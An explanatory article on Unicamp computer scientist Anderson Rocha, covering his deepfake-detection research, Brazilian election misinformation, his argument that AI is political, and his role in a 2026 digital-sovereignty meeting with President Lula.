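# Anderson Rocha on generative AI, ChatGPT and AI risk

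## Who is Anderson Rocha, and where has he spoken about generative AI?

Anderson Rocha is a computer scientist and full professor of artificial intelligence and digital forensics at the University of Campinas (Unicamp), a public university in the Brazilian state of São Paulo. He heads the university's AI laboratory, Recod.ai. Much of his research is about how to tell genuine images, recordings and text from forgeries. Since 2022 he has discussed generative AI (AI that produces new text, pictures, sound and video) in Brazilian magazines, in lectures in Brazil and Europe, and at a meeting with Brazil's president in August 2026.

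### Posts and laboratory

According to *Anderson Rocha*, his page on Unicamp's website, Rocha finished his doctorate at the university in 2009, joined the faculty the same year and began leading the Recod.ai laboratory in 2014. *Anderson de Rezende Rocha*, a profile that the São Paulo state research agency FAPESP took from his CV, lists him as a co-founder of the laboratory, director of Unicamp's Institute of Computing from 2019 to 2023 and a full professor from 2022. In 2023 the IEEE, the international association of electrical and computer engineers, made him a Fellow, its highest grade of membership. He has twice chaired the IEEE's technical committee on information forensics and security.

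Recod.ai is short for "Reasoning for Complex Data". In a news report on a campus seminar, Unicamp (2024) said the laboratory had 330 experts from around the world and was the largest of its kind at a Latin American university. In his slides *Horus* (2024), Rocha more cautiously calls it "one of the largest" in the region and gives about 350 "collaborators worldwide". Neither source says how many of them work in Campinas, so both figures are better read as the size of a network than as a headcount.

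### Projects and funders

The project closest to his public commentary is Horus, which FAPESP, the state research agency, funds from June 2024 to May 2029 with Rocha as principal investigator. Its aim is to detect and forestall "synthetic realities", a term that needs some explaining and gets it below. The grant record, FAPESP's *Horus*, sets out five lines of research:

- finding features of a file that stay informative when conditions change;
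- open-set recognition, which here means coping with kinds of fake that the detector never met in training;
- learning from data that nobody has labelled;
- combining several media, such as text and images;
- merging the results of several methods into one decision.

The team plans to apply these to deepfakes and other synthetic media, identifying who wrote a text, phishing, fact-checking, forgeries in scientific papers, attacks on biometric systems such as face recognition, and child sexual abuse material.

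In his slides, Rocha lists technical standards, regulation, technical solutions and technological literacy as responses, and says that Horus concentrates on the last two. Literacy looks like the smaller part of the project, since nearly all of the grant's eight applications are technical, although FAPESP also pays for a science journalist within it.

Horus followed somewhat similar work in the United States. Rocha's page says he worked with Purdue University from 2016 to 2024 on MediFor and Semafor, two programmes of the US defence research agency DARPA for checking the integrity of media.

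His industrial projects are less related to the subject. Samsung funds Viva Bem (2022–2031), a hub for health research with wearable devices. Shell Brasil funds work on machine learning for production data from Brazil's offshore Pre-Salt oil fields (2019–2029). He also lists H.IAAC (2020–2029), a hub for AI and cognitive architectures backed by the science ministry and the technology organisation Softex. Judging by these descriptions, none of the projects is about employment, teaching or the control of very capable AI. When Rocha talks about those topics, he is probably drawing more on general knowledge of the field than on his own results.

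He also offers keynotes, workshops and strategic advisory work. The organisations he lists on his speaking page, Unicamp's *Talks that move ideas*, include Google, Meta and Microsoft, which build generative AI.

### Generative AI, language models, deepfakes and forensics

The longest text on generative AI that carries Rocha's name is *The Age of Synthetic Realities* (Cardenuto, Yang and colleagues, 2023). It surveys how AI produces images, video, audio and text, and how investigators might recognise the results. Rocha is the last of ten authors, who come from Brazil, Hong Kong, Switzerland and the United States, so the definitions are the group's and one can't assume that he drafted any particular sentence. FAPESP supported his part of the work, and the paper's DARPA funding went to Daniel Moreira, a co-author in Chicago.

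Generative AI learns patterns from existing data and uses them to make something new. In Portuguese it is "inteligência artificial generativa", which Unicamp shortens to IAG. (The English version of the university's seminar report turns this into "AGI" in one caption. That is a slip: AGI normally stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's.)

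A large language model does this for text. It estimates which word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the step with the longer text. It learns to do this from enormous amounts of writing. Cardenuto and colleagues note that most such models in 2023 shared the basic design of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, lets people use a model of this kind through a chat window.

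Image generators work differently. Generative adversarial networks, an older family, train two competing programs. One makes pictures, the other learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves as the other does. Diffusion models had largely replaced them by 2023. Engineers add noise to real pictures step by step, and the model learns to undo the steps. It can then turn pure noise into a new picture, guided by a written description. Training is more stable than with two competing programs, but producing a picture takes many passes and therefore more computing.

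A deepfake, in ordinary use, is an image, video or recording that makes a person seem to do or say something they did not. The survey uses the word for synthetic media that replace one person's biometric traits, such as a face or voice, with another's. It distinguishes four techniques for video. An identity swap puts a new face on an existing body, face reenactment transfers one person's expressions to another's face, attribute manipulation changes details such as hair or glasses, and the fourth technique generates the whole video from scratch. The survey doesn't quite keep to its definition, because its section on deepfake images also covers removing objects from photographs and generating pictures from text prompts, which need not involve anyone's identity.

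Digital forensics examines digital material to establish where it came from and whether someone altered it. It applies the criminologist Edmond Locard's principle that "every contact leaves a trace" to files. For example, a typical camera sensor records only one colour at each point in a photograph, and the camera works out the missing colours from nearby points. In one case from Rocha's slides, the camera averages four neighbouring values, 92, 40, 76 and 28, to get a missing value of 59. Repeating this calculation across the picture leaves a faint pattern, which a patch pasted in from another photograph can disturb. Lenses, compression and shadows offer similar clues.

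Much of Rocha's slide deck is about the change brought by fully generated pictures, which have never been through a lens or a sensor. "Historically, we've always relied on artifacts", he writes, and a few slides later, "everything changed".

### What he means by "synthetic realities"

Rocha usually presents all this as "synthetic realities", a term his group did not invent. Cardenuto and colleagues say they "redefine" the phrase, which they connect with an older vision of virtual reality and the metaverse, and they cite a 2021 report on police work that has "synthetic reality" in its title. Their definition covers "any contextual digital creation or augmentation enabled by artificial intelligence methods", whether or not anybody intends to deceive.

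The word "contextual" matters most here, because the deception lies in the story the files form together. In the survey's example, someone has a chatbot write a fake news story, adds a synthetic image and video, and spreads the result on social media as if it were true. An analyst could examine each file separately and still miss the deception. Rocha's slides reduce the idea to three items: AI-driven synthetic media, context and narratives.

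The survey therefore argues that forensics should take on a larger job, moving between three ways of analyzing a video. The field has mostly treated video as a signal, searching it for odd pixels, compression or shadows. Analysts can also treat a video as a source of information and ask which device recorded it, where and when. Finally, they can ask what idea it is meant to convey, and whether it belongs to a campaign to sway public opinion or incite violence.

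Leaving intent out of the definition makes the term very broad. It covers AI-generated fashion models and software that fakes eye contact on video calls, as well as fraud and political forgeries. But the broad definition is also useful, because if most content has some AI in it, knowing that a picture is synthetic is little help in judging whether it is dishonest. The authors expected this to happen soon, writing that around 90% of digital content would be synthetic "in the upcoming years". They took the figure from the police report and gave neither a date nor a method for it, so it is hard to test and readers probably shouldn't rely on it much.

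Rocha gave talks on "synthetic realities" in the summer of 2023. In the abstract for a public lecture in Lausanne, Ecole des sciences criminelles' *Synthetic Realities* (2023), he named ChatGPT, Midjourney, DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion and Firefly as technologies "shaping these new realities". ChatGPT writes text, and the others make images, mostly from written descriptions. He promised to discuss the telltale signs that expose forgeries, the open research problems and the effects of fakes on society. University of Coimbra's *Are we Ready for Synthetic Realities* has almost the same abstract but a more balanced subtitle, which offers "the Good, the Bad and the Ugly" of generative AI. The abstract is again about exposing fakes and says little about the benefits, though he may have said more about them in the talk.

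### Where and when he has spoken

Rocha's own words are publicly available in fairly short excerpts. Magazine articles and the report on the 2024 seminar quote him directly. His lectures are documented in abstracts and slides, which are good evidence of his topics but weaker evidence of his arguments. Many of the outlets also have ties to him. Pesquisa FAPESP is published by the agency that funds Horus, and Unicamp is his employer. These ties are no reason to doubt the quotations, but he faces no objections in either the seminar report or the magazine's 2026 article.

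A brief search of the newspapers Folha de S.Paulo and O Estado de S. Paulo found no opinion article by Rocha. The search did not cover the news sites G1 and CNN Brasil, so one may well exist. In an October 2024 opinion piece on AI and invention, a writer in Jornal da Unicamp thanks Rocha for suggesting adjustments and topics.

The main dated occasions are these:

- November 2022: Rocha comments on altered videos that inverted the results of a presidential election poll, in an article whose English version is Pesquisa FAPESP (2023).
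- December 2022: he explains the technology, uses and risks of deepfakes in a video, Pesquisa FAPESP's *What is deepfake* (2022).
- June 2023: the joint survey on synthetic realities appears.
- July 2023: he lectures in Lausanne on the 13th. The Coimbra talk took place on an 18 July, and the matching abstract suggests the same year.
- 28 November 2024: he opens a Unicamp seminar on generative AI with a warning that AI is "inherently political".
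- 2025: he speaks on deepfakes, attacks on biometric systems and forged scientific publications at a workshop of IJCAI, a large international AI conference. The slides are Rocha (2025), in *Disinformation Detection*.
- April 2026: in Pesquisa FAPESP's *IA contra fake news* (2026), he describes the suspect videos that reach his laboratory through the human-rights organisation Witness.
- June 2026: the popular science magazine Superinteressante reports on a deepfake detector from Unicamp, in *Pesquisadores da Unicamp criam modelo que detecta deepfakes inéditos* (2026). The byline is Juliana Vicentini. FAPESP records a Juliana de Oliveira Vicentini as the holder of a science journalism scholarship under Rocha, within Horus, so the article very likely came from inside the project.
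- 11 August 2026: he and his Unicamp colleague Edson Borin join a meeting on AI and digital sovereignty with President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva in Brasília. Correio da Manhã's *Pesquisadores da Unicamp debatem IA e soberania digital com Lula e Alckmin* (2026) reports the two professors' views jointly and quotes neither of them.

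## What does he say about deepfakes, elections and fraud?

Most of Rocha's public comments on generative AI concern forged video. Since 2022 he has said fairly consistently that software can help expose fakes, but that people should first distrust what they receive on social media and look for its source. The software has changed a good deal, and the percentages in the press are a poor guide to how well it works.

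### The altered news broadcasts of 2022

In the weeks before Brazil's 2022 presidential election, two altered clips of Jornal Nacional, the Globo television network's main news programme, spread on social media. Both reversed the results of an opinion poll, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Deepfake*. The fact-checking group Comprova counted 2.5 million TikTok views of the August clip. In the September clip, the figures were wrong in both the graphics and the presenters' speech, and the programme warned viewers the next day that the clip was a deepfake.

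Rocha told the magazine that the clips might be deepfakes, but that only a more detailed analysis could settle the question. He added that "for us, what is important is knowing that they are fake". Bruno Sartori, whose company FaceFactory makes synthetic video for commercials and television comedy, thought the makers had cut up and reordered the real audio without using AI. He called this a "shallowfake" and said a good one can deceive people as well as a deepfake can.

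Rocha's answer is probably the right one for a voter, since the poll figures were false either way. They were also easy to check, because anyone could compare the clip with the original broadcast. The technique matters more when there is no original for comparison. A deepfake detector looks for the traces that a program leaves when it draws or changes a face. If an editor has only rearranged real footage and speech, the detector may correctly find that the face is unaltered even though the video is misleading.

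Counts of AI-made fakes and bans on them leave out ordinary edits, which remain common. O Popular reported in July 2026 on a study by the fact-checking agency Lupa, which found that deliberate omissions and selective cuts of true material were becoming more frequent in Brazilian campaigns.

Rocha told Pesquisa FAPESP that forgers usually swap a face or match the mouth to new words with a deepfake program, then finish the video in ordinary editing software. The light or contrast on the new face may then differ from the rest of the picture. His group's detector that year looked for such inconsistencies.

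### How the 2022 detector worked

Rocha developed the detector with colleagues in Hong Kong. Kong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Detect and Locate*, explain how it examines a single frame:

1. The program cuts out the face and passes it through a neural network. It collects the network's results at three depths, from fine detail to larger shapes.
2. One branch produces a map that gives each part of the face a probability of alteration. It learned to do this from fakes in which the altered areas were already marked. Flaws of colour, texture or shape can give an area away.
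3. Another branch looks at noise, the fine grain in a picture. To obtain examples for training, the team smoothed each picture with a filter and subtracted the result from the original, which leaves the grain. On a genuine face it is weak and fairly even. Where a program has redrawn a face and blended it into a background, the grain tends to be stronger and patchier.
4. The program combines the two kinds of evidence, gives more weight to the areas that the map marks as suspect, and classifies the face as real or fake.

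The map can also help reveal the forger's aim. If only the mouth has changed, for example, the forger probably wanted to make a real person appear to say something they hadn't said, rather than to replace that person.

Rocha told Pesquisa FAPESP that the detector was right 88% of the time on low-resolution videos and 95% on sharper ones. The magazine described a test on 112,000 faces, half of them real and half altered by four programs. In the paper, these faces are frames from only 140 original videos and 560 altered versions of them. The paper also reports different accuracy figures, 84.84% for heavily compressed video and 98.40% for lightly compressed video. The reason for the difference is not obvious. The standard network the team built on already scored 83.61% and 98.04%, so the new branches added little on this test.

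The low-quality result is weaker than it looks. Without the noise branch, the detector wrongly flagged 44% of real faces as fake and missed 8% of fakes. Those error rates match that version's reported accuracy of 84.56% only if about four fifths of the test faces were fake. On an even mix of real and fake faces, the same version would be right about 74% of the time.

A harder problem, Rocha noted, is that most detectors look for the flaws of well-known programs while "new applications are constantly being developed". His team reasoned that any program leaves some noise that doesn't fit the rest of the picture, and built a detector to look for it. After training on one kind of deepfake, the detector scored over 99% on familiar fakes but averaged only 63% on collections from elsewhere. The score is the AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly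 chosen real face, so guessing gives 50%.

Even so, 63% was the best average among the methods Kong and colleagues compared, so the other methods shared the weakness. Rocha said at the time that the next step was to try more programs. The detector is now mainly of historical interest.

### Fakes from unknown programs

Its successor, Open-Set DeepFake Detection (OSDFD), is meant to detect fakes from unfamiliar programs. Kong, Luo and colleagues (2024), a team of eight that includes Rocha, report in *Open-Set Deepfake Detection* that older detectors still recognised most real faces in unfamiliar collections but missed many fakes. The likely reason is that real faces look much the same across collections, while each program's fakes have their own flaws. A detector that has learned the flaws of four programs finds none of them in a fifth program's fakes, so it classifies them as real.

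OSDFD builds on a large network trained on ordinary pictures, which already captures how textures and light normally look. The team leaves that network unchanged and trains only small modules added to it, because retraining everything would risk overwriting this general knowledge. Some modules look for oddities across the whole face, and others compare each point with its neighbours. In one comparison on unfamiliar kinds of manipulation, training only the added modules gave an average AUC of 84.3%, compared with 68.2% for full retraining.

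During training, the program also mixes the "styles" of known fakes, meaning the average and spread of the values the network uses to describe a picture. Blending the styles of fakes from two forgery programs creates examples that neither program made, so the detector learns from a wider range of fakes. The team leaves the real faces unmixed.

The real faces then serve as a reference. Let R be the average distance of real faces from their common centre, and F the average distance of fakes from that same centre. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, training tries to make this quantity small:

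R + max(R − F + 0.01, 0)

The first R draws the real faces together. The rest is a penalty that disappears only once the fakes lie further out than the real faces by a small margin. A new fake can then be detected even if it doesn't resemble any known fake, if it lands far enough from the real faces.

Rocha explained the reasoning in a July 2026 interview with Acácio (2026) for Sputnik Brasil, a Russian state outlet. He said nobody knows in advance all the ways someone might forge content. The article, *O fim do jogo para as deepfakes?*, emphasizes real images, from which the system learns what is normal. But OSDFD still needs examples of fakes, and it does better with more kinds of them. Without style mixing, its AUC on one unfamiliar collection rose from about 76% to 81% as the team increased the number of forgery programs used in training from one to four.

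### What the 90% measures

Acácio also reported that the system had reached 90% recognition on unknown databases. This is very probably the 90.17% that Kong and colleagues give as the average AUC for whole videos across six unfamiliar collections. AUC measures how well the detector ranks fakes above real videos, not the share of videos it classifies correctly.

With a cut-off score that misclassifies real and fake videos at the same rate, the detector's average error rate is 16.72%, so it classifies roughly 83 videos in 100 correctly. The error rate ranges from 1.49% on the easiest collection to 27.53% on the hardest. Most of these collections date from about 2019 to 2021, well before today's video generators. The team also tested newer collections, where the average AUC for single frames was 86%.

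Compression is a more practical worry, because shared videos have often lost detail. When the team trained OSDFD on three forgery programs and tested it on heavily compressed frames from a fourth, its accuracy averaged 70.5%. The team also says that OSDFD performs worse on badly distorted pictures, analyzes each frame separately without using movement, and might work less well for some demographic groups.

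*Além do Desempenho*, an outside assessment by Lopes, Laroca and Gregio, rated five detectors on its own reliability scale from 0 to 1. OSDFD came second with 0.62, behind a detector with 0.68. Its four component scores average 0.65, so there is probably a misprint somewhere. All five detectors scored zero for resistance to deliberate attack. That score depends on the number of tests, so the zeros seem to mean that nobody had published such a test, rather than that the detectors had failed one. This gap is important for fraud because a criminal can keep adjusting a video until it gets past the detector.

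Rocha told Acácio that he expected the remaining 10% to halve within six months to a year, or between January and July 2027. If he meant the AUC, it would have to reach about 95%. An earlier version of the method, from 2023, averaged 83.86% on the same six collections. OSDFD cut the gap to a perfect score by about 40%, but this took a year or more, and part of the gain came from a larger underlying network. On that record, the forecast looks optimistic but not absurd. Even if it proves right for these collections, fakes from newer generators could be harder to detect.

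### A checking tool in WhatsApp

OSDFD runs on servers, but Rocha wants a version light enough to run on phones. He imagines a filter attached to WhatsApp, the messaging app that many Brazilians use. A user who doubted a video could tap it to request a check, and the program might show a warning that the content looks forged.

His team is starting with scams rather than deepfakes. In the interview he mentioned fake lovers, appeals for donations and requests to deposit money for a relative. This is probably a sensible start, since the victims lose money directly and the same tricks recur. But many such messages contain no altered face, so we can infer almost nothing from the OSDFD results about how well a scam filter would work.

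OSDFD's small modules reduce the computing needed for training, but to check a video, a phone would still have to run the full underlying network or send the video to a server. The better version of that network has about 303 million adjustable values. *VideoFakeD*, by Bastos, Rocha and Schwartz, describes a much smaller detector, with at most 1.6 million. It reached 96.71% accuracy on FaceForensics++, the collection that the other two detectors used for training. High scores on that collection are common, and the 2022 detector's results showed that they may not hold for unfamiliar fakes.

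Detectors also raise false alarms. Suppose 1% of 10,000 videos are fake and a detector is right 90% of the time on both fake and real videos (these numbers are invented, not Rocha's). It would flag 90 of the 100 fakes and 990 of the 9,900 real videos, so only 90 of its 1,080 alerts, or about 8%, would be correct. If the error rate halved, as Rocha hopes, about 16% of alerts would be correct.

The share of correct alerts depends heavily on which videos people check. If they tap only on videos they already doubt, and 30% of these are fake, about 79% of the alerts are correct at the original 90% accuracy. This favours the button Rocha describes over a program that scans everything. It is less clear whether his scam filter would wait for a tap or send warnings unprompted. In either case, users would need to understand that a video can mislead without triggering an alert, as the rearranged news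 broadcasts show.

In 2022 Rocha told Pesquisa FAPESP that people should begin by distrusting whatever reaches them on social media, then look into the source. He also warned that many apps store large amounts of user data, which others could use to train deepfake software. Ferreira (2026) reported in *AI accelerates misinformation, threatens democracies, survey warns* that professional fact-checkers also recommend vigilance.

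The second half of the advice, looking for the source, is more useful. Someone who distrusts everything will reject every fake, but also every real video. Looking for the source helps tell them apart, and it works against ordinary edits as well as deepfakes. But it takes time, which people rarely spend on a forwarded message.

Three students at the University of São Paulo have built a tool that does some of this checking. Pesquisa FAPESP described it in April 2026. Users forward a suspicious text, video, recording or link to a WhatsApp number, and a chatbot compares the claim with fact-checkers' articles and other trusted sources, or replies that it can't verify it. In one case it rejected a message claiming that people in the state of Paraná had to pay for a driving licence meant to be free for those on low incomes. Analysing pixels could not have shown that the claim was false. But when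 a video is new and nobody has written about it, the chatbot has little to compare it with, and a detector like Rocha's could be more useful.

A tool that works on only one app also has limited reach. In a study of anti-vaccine messages, Rocha's laboratory mapped 119 public channels and groups on Telegram. He said several groups had moved there from WhatsApp because Telegram was less closely monitored.

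### How common are deepfakes in Brazil?

Rocha told Pesquisa FAPESP that his laboratory had analysed about 10 videos with the human-rights organisation Witness in the first months of 2026, compared with 20 in all of 2025, and that such content was "apparently" spreading more. This is weak evidence of a trend, because the sample is small and the number of referrals also depends on how many people know of the service.

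Lupa's counts are larger:

| AI-made items that Lupa checked | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39 | 159 |
| Politics | 13 | 71 |
| Scams | 14 | 48 |

The total roughly quadrupled. Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026) reports that AI-made content accounted for 4.6% of Lupa's checks in 2024 and 25% in 2025, but Acácio gives 20.4% for 2025. Either percentage implies that Lupa did fewer checks in 2025, which explains part of the rise in the share. The counts also reflect what fact-checkers chose to examine, so they don't measure how much fake material was in circulation.

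Politics overtook scams in 2025, but scams still more than tripled, which gives some support to Rocha's choice to begin with them. In one case from March 2025, an altered video seemed to show the footballer Paulo Henrique Ganso offering fans free club shirts, and a link asked them for personal details and a delivery fee. The case for focusing on WhatsApp has weakened. According to Agência Brasil, the app's part in spreading misinformation fell from almost 90% to 46% in Lupa's data, as fakes spread across more platforms.

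The laboratory's actual cases take more work than the tap on a phone that Rocha has in mind. In March 2026 journalists at the news agency AFP asked, through Witness, about a video of an explosion in the Israeli port of Haifa. Mateus de Padua Vicente, one of Rocha's doctoral students, examined it frame by frame with several tools. He found smoke that was too smooth, blurred buildings and light that didn't match the sun, and concluded that the video was probably fake. A face detector such as OSDFD would not have helped. Another video, in which the president of Lebanon seemed to say that he planned to outlaw Hezbollah, was also examined and found to be fake, partly because his wristwatch changed model.

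FakeScope, one of the laboratory's tools, is meant to classify an image and explain why it looks artificial. Rossini (2026) covered research on such explanations in *Na eleição, a corrida também é para detectar o uso de IA*, a month before the October 2026 election. The explanations may be more useful to journalists than a percentage alone, because a person can check the image for the feature described, such as smoke that is too smooth.

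Rocha warned in his 2024 *Horus* slides that synthetic realities "will undermine" democracy, individual freedom and social tolerance if nobody deals with them properly. His laboratory planned a formal partnership with Lupa for the 2026 election and had already lent its deepfake detector to the police forces of both houses of Congress.

Lupa and the São Paulo university FAAP found at least 40 viral AI-made political videos and images between February and June, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database. Detection tools often failed to recognise them. The entry does not name the tools, so this is not evidence against Rocha's.

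Enforcement was another weak point. Mata (2026), in *O deepfake mais importante do Brasil avisou que era deepfake*, argued that the electoral court had written the right rule but relied on users to police it with the report button. The count by Lupa and FAAP stops before the official campaign, so it misses the period that most worried the court's president, Nunes Marques. He warned in May that a deepfake released on the eve of the second round could reach millions of voters before any judge ruled on it.

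## What does he say about ChatGPT, jobs, education, political power and advanced AI?

Rocha thinks AI affects political power in more ordinary ways, as well as through forged videos that can mislead voters. He said so on 28 November 2024, when he opened a Unicamp seminar on what generative AI means for the university. His remarks there are the closest he has come in public to a general argument about AI. He has said much less about ChatGPT, jobs and education, and a limited search found nothing from him on the dangers of very advanced AI.

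### Why he calls AI "inherently political"

According to Unicamp's report on the seminar, Rocha told the audience that AI "is not simply a tool" and differs from, for example, a Swiss army knife. His reasons run roughly as follows:

1. AI directly affects people's lives. It changes their choices, limits them and sometimes leaves them no choice at all.
2. Anything that does this also affects power and democracy.
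3. AI is therefore political, and people have "an important discussion to have" about it.

The English report is a translation, apparently by machine (one subheading reads "XNUMXst step"). It probably preserves the order of the argument, but individual words such as "inherently" may not match his Portuguese exactly.

The report gives no examples, but suppose a bank uses a program to decide on loans. The program could change an applicant's choices by offering a smaller loan, limit them by charging more in some neighbourhoods, or remove them by refusing the loan when nobody at the bank has the authority to overrule it. The program doesn't have to be generative AI, or even AI at all, since a spreadsheet rule that rejects everyone below a certain income does much the same. Rocha's argument therefore covers automated decisions in general, and arguably fits them better than it fits a chatbot, which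 people can usually ignore.

The argument also applies to generative AI, though less directly. A search engine returns a page of links, whereas a chatbot tends to give one answer, and the company behind it has a lot of influence over which questions it refuses. If a public office replaces its counter staff with a chatbot, people can no longer ignore the chatbot. Synthetic videos work differently because they change what voters believe about their options without removing any.

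Someone who thinks technology is neutral could reject the comparison with a knife, because a knife also limits people's choices when a robber is holding it, yet few would call knives political. They could add that the bank in the loan example chose the rule and should answer for it. Two university leaders at the seminar came close to this view. Ana Fratini, the vice-rector for research, said that everything created for good "can be used for evil". The rector, Antonio José de Almeida Meirelles, called himself an optimist and wanted to bring ethics into how people use new technologies. The report includes no exchange between them and Rocha.

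A defender of Rocha could answer that the person holding a knife decides each cut. With the loan program, much of the political choice is made long before anyone uses it, when someone decides which data to use, what counts as a good customer and how many good customers the bank will accept turning away by mistake. The applicant never uses the program, and the clerk who does may be unable to see or change its settings.

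A neutralist can accept all this and still say that the designers' decisions are political but the technology is not. That disagreement is mostly about words. The practical question is whether the law should cover only how AI is used, or also how companies build and train it. If the defence of Rocha above is right, rules on use alone come too late to address part of the problem.

"Inherently" could also mean something stronger, that AI favours a certain distribution of power whoever builds it. Rocha's quoted reasons don't establish this, because the effects he lists depend on what a system does and who runs it. Brazil's national academy of sciences offered some support for the stronger claim in Academia Brasileira de Ciências' *Recomendações para o avanço da inteligência artificial no Brasil* (2023). It argued that computing and AI concentrate power in a fairly small group of countries, organisations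 and people, because the well-paid work goes to those with scarce, highly specialised training. But this could change if training became more widely available, so it seems to describe the present economics of AI rather than its nature. (Rocha is an affiliate member of the academy but did not help write the report. The Anderson among its writers is Anderson da Silva Soares, a different person.)

Others in Brazil have also denied that AI is neutral. Fundação Heinrich Böll (2026), a German political foundation, reported on a seminar that started from the idea that AI reflects existing power relations and inequalities and can also change them. This argument is about which groups gain and lose, which Rocha does not discuss in his quoted remarks on choice.

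### ChatGPT and hype

Rocha mentioned ChatGPT in the abstracts of his Lausanne and Coimbra talks, but neither abstract discusses how reliable its answers are or what people should use it for. The same limited search found no interview with him on the subject. He may well have written about it on LinkedIn. According to the University of Coimbra's biography of him, LinkedIn made him a "TopVoice" in AI in 2023 for raising awareness of the technology and its possible effects on society.

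Rocha mentions hype only once, in *Speaking & Advisory*, where he promises companies that their teams will gain "the clarity to tell fact from hype". This is advertising copy, and he doesn't say which claims he considers hype.

On the same page, he offers a talk on how AI could reshape society and the economy in the 21st century, and another on a "convergence revolution" in AI, biotechnology, robotics and nanotechnology, so that phrase alone isn't good evidence that he is an AI sceptic. He probably thinks that AI is very important and that people exaggerate what particular products can do. Many researchers would agree with both, but he hasn't spelled this out in the publicly available texts.

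### Jobs and education

The same list of benefits for companies includes a "focus on creating new markets — not just cutting costs". This is the closest Rocha comes to a statement about employment. Cutting costs can mean cutting jobs, as when a call centre uses AI to answer the same number of calls with half the staff. A call centre that instead uses AI to offer support in languages it couldn't cover before might hire. New markets don't guarantee new jobs, though, because AI could do most of the new work as well.

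Rocha addresses this advice to managers and doesn't mention workers. By saying "not just", he also leaves room for cutting costs. It is fair to say that he encourages companies to look for growth, but his advice doesn't show whether he expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys.

*Inteligência artificial generativa e mercado de trabalho no Brasil*, published on Blog do IBRE by the economics institute of the Fundação Getulio Vargas, explains that an index of occupations can show where AI might affect tasks, but not how it is already affecting employment. Some exposed workers are more likely to lose their jobs, while others do work that AI complements and could become more productive and better paid. Rocha's advice amounts to a hope that companies will aim for the better outcome, and he gives no evidence on how many do.

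Rocha is on record saying even less about education, which is surprising for a professor who opened a seminar partly about teaching. The university quotes nothing from him about classrooms, essays or exams. At the same event, Ivan Toro, the vice-rector for undergraduate studies, asked professors to use generative AI transparently and ensure equal access. Rachel Meneguello, who was in charge of graduate studies, worried about creativity and original thinking.

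He offers to teach employees "the skills to put AI to work in everyday tasks", and technological literacy is one of the aims of his Horus project. Both suggest he wants people to learn about AI rather than avoid it. We can't tell from either whether he would let a student write an essay with ChatGPT.

There is no record of him applying his argument about choice to universities, though it would apply naturally. If a program marked essays or selected applicants, students would have no way to opt out and might never learn why they had failed.

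### The meeting with President Lula

The idea that AI is more than a tool came up again on 11 August 2026, at a meeting about digital sovereignty, a country's control over the data, computing and AI systems it depends on. Rocha and his colleague Edson Borin joined vice-president Geraldo Alckmin, the ministers for science and for public management, other experts and company representatives at the presidential palace in Brasília.

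Correio da Manhã attributes some positions to the two Unicamp researchers together and others to nobody in particular:

| Position | Who held it, according to the newspaper |
|---|---|
| Brazil should build AI for its own needs and stop being a mere consumer of foreign technology | Rocha and Borin, jointly |
| AI is a strategic resource for national development as well as a tool | Rocha and Borin, jointly |
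| Brazil should set its own guidelines for infrastructure, data processing and information security | The participants in general |
| Brazil should keep and process data on its own territory, and ministries should share it securely | No named speaker |
| The aim is autonomy to meet local needs, without directly rivalling the United States or China | No named speaker |
| Brazil's abundant clean energy and rare earths give it an advantage | Alckmin |
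| Research and innovation need more money | Lula |

President Lula, at least, aimed for autonomy without rivalry. Correio do Povo's *Lula sobre IA* quotes him as saying that Brazil was ready to compete with itself, not with China and the United States, and *Lula defende soberania digital e diz que Brasil está pronto* (Abrão, 2026) reported much the same. Rocha may agree, but no source quotes him on this.

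The meeting took place less than eight weeks before a presidential election. Lima (2026), in *Lula discute soberania e IA com ministros, professores e empresas*, linked it to an impression within the government that the United States would try to influence the vote. Digital sovereignty was therefore a campaign theme as well as a technical one, which is context for the more sweeping statements, such as Lula's claim that the meeting was the definitive start of Brazil's entry into the age of AI.

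The goal of autonomy is not entirely clear, because a country can control some parts of an AI system and not others. Suppose a ministry stores its data in a Brazilian data centre, on imported chips, and analyses the data with an American company's model. The data stay in Brazil, but the foreign suppliers could still raise their prices, stop selling chips or withdraw the model. Building everything at home would remove these risks at an enormous cost, so a middle-income country has to decide which kinds of dependence to accept. The newspaper doesn't report which kinds Rocha and Borin would accept. Rocha evidently doesn't think that autonomy means refusing foreign partners, since his funders have included Samsung, Shell and the US defence agency DARPA.

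Trained people may be harder to obtain than electricity. The Academia Brasileira de Ciências noted that Brazil produced fewer than 400 doctorates in all of computing in 2016. The United States produced about 1,800 in 2021, and 19% of those graduates, or roughly 340, specialised in AI, nearly as many as Brazil's total for the whole field. These figures are old, but the academy also described a problem that is slow to fix. Low research grants push good students out of universities, and many go abroad, which leaves fewer people to train the next generation. Speakers at a Brasília conference also named talent and data centres as the areas where Brazil needs to invest, according to Correio Braziliense's *O Brasil na luta pela soberania digital* (2025).

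Ten days after the meeting, Veja's *Lula anuncia investimentos de R$ 2,3 bilhões em inteligência artificial* (2026) reported that Lula had announced R$2.3 billion of investment in AI. The programme covers supercomputing, a "Brazilian Cloud", open-architecture chips and work on algorithmic transparency, according to Convergencia Latina's *Lula announces supercomputer installation in Rio Grande do Norte* (2026). Governments rarely put together a programme of this size in ten days, so the meeting probably had little influence on it. In 2023 the academy wanted a new AI agency with about R$1 billion a year for five years. The R$2.3 billion is a little under half of that total, although the two sums pay for different things.

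National control does not resolve the concern Rocha raised in 2024 about systems that limit people's choices, because a system built in Brazil can limit them as easily as a foreign one. A Brazilian welfare program, for example, could reject a claim without explanation. If ministries share their data, public services may improve, but the state will also know more about each citizen. The work on algorithmic transparency could help if it lets people find out why a system decided against them. Someone who accepts Rocha's argument about choice should probably care about that work at least as much as about the supercomputer.

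### Brazil's AI bill

The search found no position of Rocha's on the country's main AI bill, PL 2338/2023. By October 2025, the Senate had passed the bill, and a special committee of the Chamber of Deputies had finished its public hearings and begun a series of seminars.

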